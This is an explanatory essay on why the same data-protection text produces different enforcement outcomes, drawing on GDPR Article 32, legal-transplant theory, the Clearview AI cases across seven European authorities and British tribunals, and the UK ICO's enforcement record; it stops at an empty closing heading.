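# Why identical legal text produces divergent outcomes, and what that implies for AI safety standards

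## How a legal text becomes an outcome

Laws with the same wording often produce different results when different regulators and courts apply them. One country's regulator may fine a company for security arrangements that a neighbouring country's regulator accepts, although both enforce the same sentence of the same law. Because the wording is identical, the difference must arise in the steps between the text and the outcome.

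The question matters wherever governments agree on a shared text and expect it to produce the same results. The European Union (EU) has built much of its common market this way, American states borrow from one another's statutes, and lawmakers and standards bodies are now writing common rules for the safety of artificial intelligence. An outcome is what follows from a rule in practice: whether an authority opens a case, whether it finds a breach, what remedy it orders, whether anyone carries out the remedy, and how firms behave afterwards. Divergence means different outcomes for similar conduct under the same or nearly the same text.

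### From the text to the result

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its *Article 32 Security of processing* is a good example of open wording. It requires organisations that handle personal data to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" so that their security fits the risk. What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the kind of processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people might be. The article mentions encryption, but only "as appropriate", and it doesn't specify how much to spend or list acceptable login systems.

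Suppose a thief uses an employee's leaked password to copy the customer records of an online shop. The shop had encrypted its backups but never asked staff for a second proof of identity at login. A series of decisions determines whether the shop broke the law and what follows if it did.

Some of them come before the theft. The GDPR applies directly, but each member state still has to set up and fund a data protection authority, the public body that enforces the law, and fit it into national procedure. According to the GDPR's preamble, Danish law has no administrative fines of this kind, so Danish courts impose the fine as a criminal penalty. Elsewhere, officials usually impose it. The authority also publishes guidance. If that guidance recommends a second login step for anyone with access to customer records, the shop looks careless for not having one, but if the guidance doesn't mention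 the subject, the shop can argue that it did what other shops do.

The shop must normally report the theft to the authority within 72 hours, and its customers may complain. The authority then decides how far to pursue the case. The GDPR obliges it to investigate complaints "to the extent appropriate", which is another phrase open to interpretation. Officials may open a full investigation, send a letter of advice or close the file. Letters of advice and closed files often produce no published decision, so anyone who compares published decisions misses them.

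If officials investigate, they must reach a finding. One investigator might stress that a second login step costs almost nothing, while another might give more weight to the encrypted backups and the shop's small size. Both would be applying Article 32 as written. Officials have even more discretion over the remedy, which can be a reprimand, an order to improve security, a ban on processing, or a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

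The shop may appeal, and national law determines how far the judges may remake the decision rather than only correct legal errors. A fine under appeal can go unpaid for years, and a company with no assets in the country may never pay. An order to improve security achieves little unless somebody checks that the company has complied. The last stage is behaviour, which the process is meant to influence and which is the hardest part to observe. The shop may add the login step or treat the fine as a business cost, and other shops will decide for themselves how to respond.

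Modest differences at each step of this path multiply. Suppose one authority opens a case after 60% of such thefts, finds a breach in 80% of those cases and fines half of the shops in breach. It fines 24 of every 100 affected shops. A second authority, with rates of 40%, 60% and 30%, fines about seven. The two authorities' rates differ by only 20 percentage points at each step, but an affected shop in the first country is more than three times as likely to be fined.

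### Degrees of sameness

"The same law" can mean several things, and they differ in how much they allow an observer to conclude.

- **The same text and the same facts.** Several authorities judge one company's one practice, or two authorities judge the same firm in turn, as federal and state supervisors do with some American banks. Neither the wording nor the conduct can then explain a difference. Such cases are rare and valuable.
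- **The same text in different countries.** An EU regulation is the standard example. Britain's copy of the GDPR after Brexit is another: *Article 32 Security of processing* in British law opens with the same words as the EU original. Courts, firms and economies differ around the text.
- **One directive in several national versions.** The legislatures share a goal but each writes its own law, so wording and enforcement vary together.
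- **Similar statutes.** Legislatures copy from one another or tackle the same subject separately. Here an observer must first rule out the dull explanation that a small difference in drafting did the work.

Article 288 of the *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, distinguishes regulations from directives. A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", while a directive binds each state as to the result but leaves it "the choice of form and methods". Each state writes the directive into national law, a step lawyers call transposition. The working time directive, EUR-Lex's example, sets rest periods and a limit on weekly hours, and each state then makes its own law on how to apply them. Even regulations are not perfectly uniform, because certain states have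 opt-outs from some of them, according to EUR-Lex.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what both kinds of law mean. A national court that is unsure how to read a provision may send it a question, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed generally must. The Court of Justice replies with a binding interpretation, and the national court decides the case. In December 2023, the Court of Justice answered questions about Article 32 that arose after hackers took data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inappropriate, that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate, and that national courts must assess those measures concretely. The ruling settled who has to prove what, but left national judges to decide whether any particular login system is appropriate.

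The Court of Justice is also limited to matters that litigation brings before it, so it cannot correct an authority that closes files if nobody challenges the closures in court. British courts have been unable to refer data protection questions to it since the end of 2020.

### What could cause the difference

Four causes are candidates, and each should leave its own traces.

Regulator culture is an authority's settled habits in choosing cases and remedies, such as preferring advice to fines. These habits should appear before a judge is involved and should be similar whether the firm is large or small, foreign or local. The cleanest test compares how different authorities treat the same firm under the same law.

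If courts cause the divergence, two authorities will reach similar decisions that have different outcomes on appeal, or an authority will change its practice soon after a judgment. But courts can also influence disputes they never hear, because officials who expect to lose bring fewer cases.

Resources are money, staff and technical skill. An authority short of them will probably build up backlogs and avoid complicated cases, but handle the simple cases it finishes much as a richer authority would. More money should narrow the difference between the two. If an authority's budget doubles and its enforcement hasn't changed after a few years, the shortage of resources was probably not what held it back.

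Incentives are what the people who apply the rule, or the government behind them, stand to gain or lose by being strict. A government may want to keep a large employer's jobs and tax revenue, and an inspector may depend on fees from the firm under inspection. If incentives explain leniency, it should be greatest where these interests are strongest. An authority that sends friendly letters to corner shops and multinationals alike probably has a gentle culture. If it fines the shops but sends only letters to a multinational headquartered in the capital, incentives may be the reason, although it may simply lack the staff to take on the multinational's lawyers. A more direct test would be to change who pays the inspector while keeping the rules and staff the same.

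These causes also affect one another. A government that wants to keep an employer from leaving can underfund the regulator, which makes a problem of incentives look like a shortage of resources. Officials who repeatedly lose in court can become cautious and remain so after the judges who ruled against them have left. Because the causes are hard to separate, the most useful evidence comes from natural experiments, in which events outside the control of those studied change one factor while the others stay nearly constant.

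### Why totals of fines mislead

Ranking countries by the fines they impose is a poor way to compare enforcement, because the size of the fines also depends on where companies choose to base themselves. Suppose two authorities each fine firms 1% of turnover for a certain breach. If one country is home to a company with a turnover of €100 billion and the largest firm in the other turns over €100 million, the first authority can impose a fine of €1 billion, while the second can impose at most €1 million. The GDPR strengthens this effect, since the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads on its cross-border cases.

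Differences in caseloads and complaints also distort total fines. A country with more businesses that handle data will have more breaches to punish, and a regulator will hear about more breaches where consumer groups are active. A low total might mean that firms comply because they fear the regulator. Average fines can mislead too, because an authority that settles every minor breach with a letter will fine only the grave ones, so the most lenient regulator in Europe could report the highest average. A fair comparison would follow similar breaches by similar firms from the first report to the final payment, and express fines as a share of turnover.

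### Law in books, and law that travels

The American jurist Roscoe Pound gave the gap between legal text and outcome its usual name in a 1910 article, "Law in Books and Law in Action". Decoux's *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* (2016) is a French translation with a commentary. Pound begins with Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn, who try to dig a friend out of a hut with knives because prisoners in books always use knives. After hours of digging and blisters, Tom throws his knife away, asks for a knife, and digs on with the pickaxe he is given. Pound thought judges do much the same when they keep the old words of the law but change what they do under them.

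One of Pound's examples comes close to a controlled comparison. The highest court of New York and the Supreme Court of the United States both tested laws on working hours against constitutional guarantees of liberty and property, and they disagreed twice. The New York judges rejected limits on hours in public contracts, which the Supreme Court had accepted, and upheld limits for bakers, which the Supreme Court then struck down in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). Pound also found divergence within a single system, where rich suspects got the procedure described in textbooks while the police bullied confessions out of poor ones.

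Pound blamed lawyers' closed habits of thought, rigid legislation, and slow and expensive administration. Culture and resources, two of the candidate causes, are recognisable in this list, but Pound gave less attention to incentives. Decoux reports that the historian David Rabban criticised Pound for attributing the courts' hostility to social legislation to an individualist philosophy and passing over the political and economic interests that may have been behind it.

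Pound was writing about one country. Comparative lawyers study whether a rule keeps its effect when it moves to another, and Graziadei, in an Oxford Handbook chapter, traces the prominence of this question to the legal historian Alan Watson. Watson's *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974) challenged the belief that law and society are closely connected. Rules on marital property, for example, passed from the Visigoths into Spanish law, from Spain to California, and from California to other western states. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission had reported that English and Scottish teams working on a common contract law thought in opposite ways. Watson found this too academic and argued that practising lawyers and business people noticed only differences in the rules.

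Legrand, in *A impossibilidade de "transplantes jurídicos"*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 essay, quotes that passage to attack it. Legrand argues that a rule consists of words and their meaning, and that interpreters supply much of the meaning from their language, schooling and expectations, often without noticing. When the words move abroad, new interpreters supply a new meaning, so the original rule has not moved. At best, "a meaningless form of words" has moved, in the English wording that Jamieson quotes.

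Legrand and Watson disagree less than they seem to. Legrand accepts that texts move between legal systems, and Watson later wrote that he had long believed a transplanted rule was not the same as it had been at home. They disagree partly about the word "transplant" and partly about how much difference the new surroundings make. The second disagreement is the one that matters for shared rules, but neither man's argument provides a way to measure that difference.

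Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, tried to specify when the difference will be large. He objected that Legrand could not explain the many transfers that had gone quickly and smoothly, and that Watson ignored the outside pressures that make lawyers borrow. In Teubner's account, rules with only loose ties to the society around them move fairly easily, though local lawyers still recast them in their own style. Rules tightly tied to a particular field, such as politics or the economy, act as irritants when imported. Lawyers rework the rule, businesses react in their own way, and lawyers respond to that reaction. The result may resemble neither the foreign model nor the old domestic law.

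Teubner's test case was good faith. Under a 1993 EU directive, which Britain implemented in 1994, a consumer contract term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. German judges had used good faith for decades to add duties to inform and cooperate, restrain the abuse of rights and rewrite contracts when circumstances changed drastically. English judges had no such general doctrine, and in *Walford v Miles* (1992) they had dismissed a duty to negotiate in good faith as "unworkable in practice". Teubner expected them to develop the new rule from familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant, without the German system of concepts.

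The economies also differed. German firms depended on long-term relationships and strong trade associations, British firms on competition and short-term finance. Duties of cooperation that suited German firms would have little application in Britain, where Teubner thought good faith would instead limit what powerful companies could do to weaker parties. He cited a 1983 British case in which a seed merchant relied on a clause limiting its liability to a farm. The judges treated the whole seed trade's use of similar clauses over many years as a point against the clause. German law treated standard terms the same whether one firm or a trade association had drafted them.

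Teubner made this forecast in 1998. He called parts of it a guess and did not count decisions to test it, though someone could. If he is right, divergence should be widest under open-worded duties whose meaning depends on local business practice, and narrower under self-contained technical rules. "Appropriate measures" falls somewhere between. Encryption works the same way in Dublin and Athens, but officials in the two cities may well disagree about what a small shop can afford and what a careful one would do.

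## Clearview AI: one company judged by many authorities under the same data protection law

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces. Between 2021 and 2024, authorities in seven European countries examined this practice under the GDPR or Britain's copy of it. All seven concluded that the company had broken the law, though Hamburg's conclusion was provisional. Their remedies ranged from the deletion of one man's facial data to a fine of €30.5 million.

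The First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the British ruling on the company's first appeal, describes in detail how Clearview works. Clearview's programs visit public websites, copy the photographs they find and discard those without a face. Software converts each face into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes its features, and stores similar vectors close together. The company also keeps the photograph, its web address and, for pictures from social media, the name and description on the profile. A police officer who wants to identify somebody uploads a picture, and the system returns up to 120 photographs of similar faces with links to the pages they came from. The officer decides whether they show the same person, and may learn from those pages where the person works, who their partner is or whether they have been arrested. By October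 2022 the database held over 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

The Clearview decisions come close to a controlled comparison. Clearview runs one database and cannot tell where the people in it live, so every authority was looking at the same conduct. The authorities also applied nearly identical text. Britain reworded some provisions on the law's scope after Brexit, but the First-tier Tribunal found that the question before it was still the same. Clearview has no office in the EU, so no authority took the lead for the others, and each reached its own decision. All the fines were against one company, so differences in firm size cannot distort the comparison.

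Even the complaints were partly coordinated. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* describes how the charity complained to the British and French authorities on 27 May 2021, while allied groups filed similar complaints in Italy, Greece and Austria. The groups argued that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting the pictures and that it processed biometric data, which identifies people by their bodies, without consent.

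### Agreement on the breach, disagreement on the remedy

| Authority | Date of decision | Breach found | Order | Fine | Paid by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | Yes, provisionally | Delete one complainant's biometric hash (intended order) | None | No fine to pay |
| France | December 2021 | Yes | Stop, and delete within two months | €20 million (October 2022) and €5.2 million (May 2023) | Nothing |
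| Italy | February 2022 | Yes | Stop and delete | €20 million | Nothing |
| Britain | May 2022 | Yes | Stop and delete UK residents' data | £7.55 million | Nothing; in litigation |
| Greece | July 2022 | Yes | Stop and delete | €20 million | Nothing |
| Austria | May 2023 | Yes | Delete one complainant's data; appoint an EU representative | None | No fine to pay |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | Yes | Stop and delete | €30.5 million | Nothing |

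Each authority had to decide whether the law applied to a company with no office in its territory, and then whether the company had broken it. Every authority answered yes to both questions. According to SCL's *First-Tier Tribunal overturns fine of £7.5 million by ICO on Clearview AI*, the British regulator found that Clearview had no process to stop it keeping data indefinitely and didn't meet the higher standards for biometric data. The regulator also found that Clearview asked people for additional personal information, including photos, when they wanted to know whether they were in its database.

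The seven readings of the text were not independent. Several authorities received much the same legal arguments from the complainants, and the later ones could read the earlier decisions. Clearview also often did not take part in the proceedings. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia, found that the company never responded to the Greek authority, left the French order unanswered and skipped its French sanction hearing. Agreement among officials who have heard mostly one side is fairly weak evidence that a text is clear. When Clearview did argue its case before British judges, the first ruling was in its favour.

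The remedies varied much more. The Hamburg case began with Matthias Marx, a resident who discovered that Clearview had a biometric profile of him. After investigating for more than 11 months, the authority proposed to make Clearview delete the hash, the string of numbers representing Marx's face, but not the photographs themselves. The group noyb, which had made legal submissions in the case, objected in *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021) that the authority could have protected every European resident with a general order. It made a similar complaint about Austria in *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued* (2023), which reports that the authority there ordered deletion for the one complainant and declined to impose a general ban, though it said it might do so later.

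The French authority gave Clearview two months to comply before fining it, then added a second penalty when it still had not complied. Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million without first giving it time to comply. The usual ceiling for such breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Dutch authority exceeded €20 million, presumably by fining each breach separately. Britain announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million in November 2021, roughly what Italy and Greece later imposed, but its final fine was worth about €9 million.

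Regulator culture is a natural explanation for this spread, but the cases also began differently, which makes their outcomes harder to compare. Hamburg was handling one man's complaint, four months before the coordinated campaign, and Austria's decision also concerned an individual. Where national procedure deals with complaints and penalties separately, a complaint decision without a fine doesn't prove that the authority is lenient. The British case did not start from a complaint at all, according to the First-tier Tribunal. It grew out of a joint investigation with Australia's regulator, as Castro-Edwards notes in *Clearview AI Inc wins appeal against £7.5m Information Commissioner’s Office fine*. A shortage of staff is a less convincing explanation, since every authority finished its investigation and established a breach. Economic interest is also less convincing, since Clearview had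 no local jobs or tax payments that a government might want to protect.

The large fines are also hard to interpret. Two sources told Solomon that the Greek authority had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight. "We don't expect to get the payment," a Greek official said. An authority can be severe when it doesn't expect to collect, because the fine won't bankrupt anyone or cost the country an employer. Greece's €20 million fine is therefore a poor guide to how the same officials would treat a Greek company with local employees. Hamburg and Austria could have been just as severe but weren't, so the case for a difference in habits is somewhat stronger for them than for Greece.

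### The British appeals

The first question in Clearview's British appeal was whether the law applied to the company, and two provisions were in dispute. Article 3 covers a company outside the country if its data processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. Article 2 of the EU text exempts data handled as part of an activity outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and the British version keeps that exemption for foreign companies in a different way.

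The First-tier Tribunal heard the case in November 2022 and decided it in October 2023. Clearview argued that its system matched faces and could not recognise or analyse behaviour, and that it knew of no clients using the results to monitor anyone. The Information Commissioner, then head of the British regulator, replied that clients could learn from the results what people did over time, and that Clearview's work was closely tied to its clients' work.

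On this point the tribunal largely sided with the Commissioner. It reasoned that a description of behaviour includes a verb, whereas a name or a hair colour only identifies someone. Police wanted both kinds of information. In one example, investigators used Clearview to find a wanted person who had posted travel plans online. The tribunal did not think Clearview itself monitored anybody, because sorting vectors was a mathematical exercise that revealed nothing about behaviour. But it found that Clearview's work was "related to" its clients' monitoring, because the database existed only to serve them. On any other reading, a company could escape the law by leaving the monitoring to a separate firm.

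Clearview won on the exclusion. The tribunal accepted evidence that all its clients were foreign police or security bodies, or contractors doing such work, and both sides agreed that the law could not bind foreign governments. The tribunal concluded that Clearview's own processing fell outside the law as well, so the Commissioner had no power to issue the fine or the order. It did not consider whether Clearview had broken the rules.

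The Commissioner did not get permission to appeal until January 2025, according to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, an account by 11KBW, the barristers' chambers whose members represented both sides. That October, three Upper Tribunal judges reversed the earlier ruling (*The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated*, 2025). They found almost no reasoning in it to explain why an exemption for Clearview's clients should also cover Clearview itself.

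Clearview tried to provide that reasoning. Its barrister argued that a police force's upload of a picture and Clearview's search for it are "two sides of the same coin", and that regulating the search would indirectly regulate a foreign state. The judges thought that the two parties did separate jobs one after the other, as in many electronic transactions. Clearview did not claim to be the agent of any government, and the judges knew of no rule of international law that protects an independent company merely because it sells services to a state.

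The Commissioner thought the exclusion covered foreign governments but not their private suppliers. Privacy International, which had joined the case, argued that it only marked the boundary between the EU's powers and those of its member states. The judges preferred Privacy International's reading. They compared the EU to a members' club, whose rules would hardly need a provision about non-members. They added that Clearview would have lost on either reading.

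The Upper Tribunal went further than the first ruling on monitoring. Clearview argued that monitoring requires somebody to analyse or use the material, and that it arranged its pictures by face rather than by behaviour. The Commissioner's side gave the example of a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby. The judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring people even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that somebody could. They also pointed out that anyone interested in people's behaviour would file the material by person. Automated collection and sorting can therefore count as monitoring if the material is meant for possible profiling later, including by someone else.

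The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules, but Clearview first received permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). That court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. This outline comes from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that opposes Clearview and argues that the appeal must fail if the answer to the first question is yes. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's position that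 its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal must still hear its challenge to the findings of breach and the fine, more than four years after the regulator imposed it.

Courts affected the British outcome, since one ruling removed the regulator's power to act and another restored it. Both tribunals were British and disagreed about the same facts and the same words, so the reversal should not be treated as a difference between British and continental judges. The Upper Tribunal also drew heavily on European material. It treated a Court of Justice judgment from before the end of the Brexit transition as binding and a later one as persuasive, and it found guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's authorities,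 helpful. Its ruling brought Britain back into line with the continental regulators on whether the law applied. Privacy International mentions an appeal only against the British fine, so the case provides no French or Greek judgment to compare with the British ones.

### Collecting from a company abroad

France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands had fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million by April 2025, and Solomon found that the company had paid nothing by then. It apparently had not deleted the data either, although it claimed in the Hamburg case to have deleted some. The strict authorities had achieved little more than the lenient ones on the last two steps from text to outcome: compliance with the remedy and a change in behaviour.

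The main obstacle is that Clearview has no offices or known assets in the EU. The GDPR requires a company in this position to appoint a representative there, but Clearview never did. Greece sent notice of its fine through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, where nobody from the company came to collect it. Italy also tried through its consulate and got no reply. In 2024 its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. Even a delivered notice might not have helped. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which Solomon cites, warned that countries such as the United States don't normally enforce another state's administrative fines unless a treaty requires it, and no such treaty exists here.

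Some authorities have therefore turned to people they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face heavy penalties for using Clearview, and it has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable. The French regulator reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission. Clearview says it has no customers or place of business in the EU and is not subject to the GDPR. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also argued that it could not delete the data of French residents because a photograph doesn't reveal who is French.

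Clearview has filtered photographs by location when it agreed to. In May 2022, under a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois. It also stopped creating vectors from images with Illinois metadata and from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview could use location data to identify pictures taken in Britain but had not done so. The Illinois dispute arose under different law, so it is not another test of the same text. Clearview may have responded differently there because American courts can enforce their orders against it at home. The filter is limited because, by Clearview's own estimate, only about 2% of its images carried location data. Clearview could have done the same for pictures marked as taken in Paris or Athens, but most photographs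 of people who live there would probably have stayed in the database.

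## Britain's copy of the GDPR after Brexit

Britain kept the wording of the GDPR almost unchanged after Brexit, but it left the institutions that had helped keep its application of the law in line with the rest of Europe. If those institutions mattered a great deal, British outcomes should have since diverged from those in the EU. The regulator and the courts provide separate tests of this, because each lost a different European check.

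### The text and its surroundings

The GDPR applied in Britain from May 2018 until the Brexit transition ended in December 2020, when the UK GDPR replaced it. Most of the changes to the text were mechanical, such as replacing EU institutions with British ones. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a ruling on compensation for a data breach, the Court of Appeal noted that nobody had suggested a material difference between the two versions.

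The law and institutions around the text changed much more. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a separate right to the protection of personal data, no longer applies in Britain. British judges rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, an older treaty outside the EU that protects private life but has no separate right to data protection. Court of Justice rulings from before the end of 2020 still generally bind British courts, which "may have regard" to later rulings but need not follow them. The British regulator lost its seat on the European Data Protection Board, which can overrule a national authority in a cross-border dispute. The EU still exerts some pressure, because personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

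Parliament began to change the wording with the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025. Among other things, the Act lists purposes for which an organisation may use data without weighing its own interests against those of the people concerned, and it loosens the limits on fully automated decisions. Much of it took effect on 5 February 2026. So the British and EU texts were the same from May 2018 to December 2020 and nearly the same for about five years after that. Almost all of the British regulator's figures up to March 2025 come from this period, and most of the following year falls within it too.

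### A regulator that prefers advice

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK GDPR. It can issue fines, binding orders called enforcement notices, and formal criticisms called reprimands, which have no direct legal effect. Its reporting years run from April to March.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach reports that led to an investigation | 6% | 3% | 2% |
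| Reprimands | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| UK GDPR fines | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Total of those fines | £13 million | £3.8 million | £32.4 million |
| Complaints answered within 90 days | about 85% | 30% | 27% |

The figures for the first two years come from *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25* (Erdos, 2025), a critical review by a Cambridge law professor. The 2025–26 figures come from *Objective 1* (ICO, 2026), a chapter of the ICO's latest annual report, and *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by solicitors. The ICO issued no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR in 2024–25 and two in 2025–26.

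The critics' most striking figure is a fall in investigations from 285 in 2023–24 to 43 in 2024–25, but the two numbers may not count the same thing. Organisations reported 12,412 breaches in 2024–25, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*, so even if only 3% were investigated, as the table shows, there would have been about 370 investigations. SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25* lists 15 completed cyber investigations separately from 61 "incidents", so the ICO evidently records some inquiries under another name. The 43 is probably the number of full investigations it completed. Its quarterly scorecard (ICO, 2025) shows only 17 closing in the first three months of 2025, including criminal cases. The drop in reprimands and the halving of the share of breach reports investigated are safer evidence of a decline. That share fell further in 2025–26, to 2%, but breach reports rose by 40%,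 so the number of investigations may have stayed roughly level.

The recovery in fines is also smaller than it seems. Fines on Reddit (£14.47 million, for its handling of children's data) and the outsourcing company Capita (£14 million, after a cyber-attack) account for 88% of the 2025–26 total. A single £12.7 million fine on TikTok made up nearly all of the 2023–24 total. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) puts the 2025–26 total at £33.8 million by including fines for nuisance marketing, and £18.3 million of that is still under appeal.

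Ordinary cases rarely go this far. The ICO closed 91% of breach reports in 2025–26 with informal advice and another 7% with no further action, as Bishop and colleagues note. According to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection* page, the ICO had found 7,518 infringements in complaints from the public, opened nine formal investigations and taken five formal actions. These figures presumably cover no more than two years, because the ICO keeps the statistics only that long. In these cases the ICO readily found breaches but almost always chose a mild remedy.

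By Erdos's count, Germany and Spain each imposed more than 200 fines in the year when the ICO imposed two. Spain has fewer people than Britain, so population can't explain the gap. Procedure may explain some of it, since the German total combines fines from separate authorities in each federal state. An authority that settles small complaints with small fines will also record many more fines than one that settles them with letters, but that choice of remedy is part of the divergence at issue here.

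Erdos argues that the ICO's practice also conflicts with the text. According to the GDPR's preamble, which still guides interpretation of the British version, authorities should impose fines for any infringement that is not minor. The courts have been less demanding. In September 2024, the Court of Justice held in a German case that an authority need not fine or otherwise correct every breach if it has good reason to think this unnecessary. The Court of Appeal had already allowed the ICO wide discretion over complaints in *Delo* (2023). Erdos, writing on the media law blog Inforrm, nevertheless points to that court's remark that the Commissioner sometimes "cannot decline to act". The same text can therefore allow one authority to fine hundreds of organisations a year and another to fine a handful.

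#### Why the ICO holds back

A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) lists the equivalent of 1,050 full-time staff, 39 more than a year earlier, and a surplus of £5.5 million. Most of the surplus came from higher income than expected, so managers may not have been able to plan for it. The staff also handle freedom of information cases. Even so, Erdos considers the ICO probably the best-resourced data protection authority in the world.

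The ICO has more complaints than it can handle, but its delays began before complaints surged in 2025–26. In 2024–25 complaints rose by only 6.5%, while the share that the ICO answered within 90 days fell from about 85% to 30%. The next year complaints rose from 42,315 to 76,743, and the number of open cases nearly doubled to 31,321.

Political pressure may also contribute. The government has urged regulators to promote economic growth, and the *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (2024), by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, blamed such pressure and "resource pragmatism" for weak enforcement. But if the ICO were mainly protecting important employers, it would be odd to fine Capita £14 million while settling thousands of lesser cases with advice. The ICO's restraint extends beyond such employers, so regulator culture explains it better.

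Erdos also blames culture, citing the former Information Commissioner, John Edwards, who said in November 2024 that large or numerous fines were not the best way to influence companies. To show that this culture is specific to the ICO rather than common to British regulators, Erdos cites 5,898 formal enforcement actions over food hygiene in 2023–24. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because most misuse of data happens out of sight, while a hygiene inspector can see the dirt in a kitchen.

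Arnold (2026), in *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer’s foreword*, describes the ICO's enforcement as more focused and judges it by changes in behaviour. The ICO rejects the number of formal actions as a measure of its work. The best evidence for this view concerns cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. After a campaign that relied largely on talks, 979 of the 1,000 most visited British websites passed the ICO's checks, and it sent preliminary enforcement notices to those that still failed. This change in what firms do matters more than the number of fines. But anyone can check a cookie banner by opening the page, and a firm with poor internal security has less reason to expect that the ICO will notice.

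The audit results are harder to interpret. Organisations accepted 99% of the ICO's audit recommendations in 2025–26. Of the 359 accepted recommendations that auditors followed up in the last quarter, organisations had completed 203 and were still working on the other 156.

### Fewer fines for public bodies

In June 2022, Edwards announced that the ICO would reserve fines on public bodies for the most serious cases, reduce those it did impose, and rely more on warnings, reprimands and enforcement notices. The ICO argues that taxpayers' money is better spent on prevention than on punishment. Erdos objects that the policy has no basis in statute. The EU text lets each member state decide by law whether its authorities may fine public bodies, and Germany has largely ruled such fines out. Britain's Parliament allowed them, but the regulator chose to use them sparingly. Ministries in both countries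 may therefore escape fines, but in Britain this results from the regulator's policy rather than legislation.

Under the policy, the ICO gave the Electoral Commission only a reprimand after a cyber-attack exposed the electoral records of 40 million people. The policy still allows fines. The ICO fined Northern Ireland's police £750,000 over a leak that affected 9,400 officers and staff, and in December 2025 it fined Police Scotland £66,000 for extracting the whole contents of a person's phone without adequate safeguards.

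The leak of Afghan names was a much harder test. In February 2022, someone at the Ministry of Defence released a spreadsheet with 33,000 lines about almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after the Taliban takeover. The leak put up to 100,000 people, including family members, at risk of serious harm. The public did not learn of it until July 2025, when a court lifted a superinjunction, an order that forbids people to reveal either the information or the order itself.

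The ICO did not carry out its own full investigation, and issued no fine, enforcement notice or reprimand. Yet in December 2023 it had fined the same ministry £350,000 for emails in 2021 that exposed 265 Afghan applicants. It halved that fine under its public sector policy, but Edwards said at the time that breaches which endangered lives called for the full sanctions of the law. Both cases involved the same law, ministry and type of danger, and the leak that drew no formal action was far larger. The public sector policy can't by itself explain the difference, because it was already in force when the ICO imposed the earlier fine.

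Edwards defended the decision before a House of Commons committee. The ICO had overseen the ministry's investigation and was satisfied that the ministry had taken the steps needed to prevent another such leak. The case also involved a court injunction and highly classified information, and the ICO has since reviewed which of its staff need higher security clearance. Secrecy could well have made an ordinary investigation difficult, but it is a weaker reason for taking no formal action after the leak became public in July 2025.

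In November 2025, more than 70 organisations, academics and practitioners asked the committee to open an inquiry. Their letter, Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner’s Performance* (2025), describes a "collapse in enforcement activity". Erdos signed the letter, which cites his figures, so it isn't independent support for them. The signatories also argue that the public sector policy has weakened deterrence. In its own review, the ICO found that the average number of reported breaches rose by 11% after the policy began, and that complaints about public bodies rose by 8%. These increases are weak evidence by themselves, because staff may have become better at spotting and reporting breaches, and without a comparison group nobody can tell what would have happened under the old policy.

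In January 2026 the government signed an agreement with the ICO for a central data protection team, new training for civil servants and a yearly public statement on progress. Edwards resigned that June amid an independent workplace investigation. A new body with a board, the Information Commission, is to replace the ICO.

#### Restraint before Brexit

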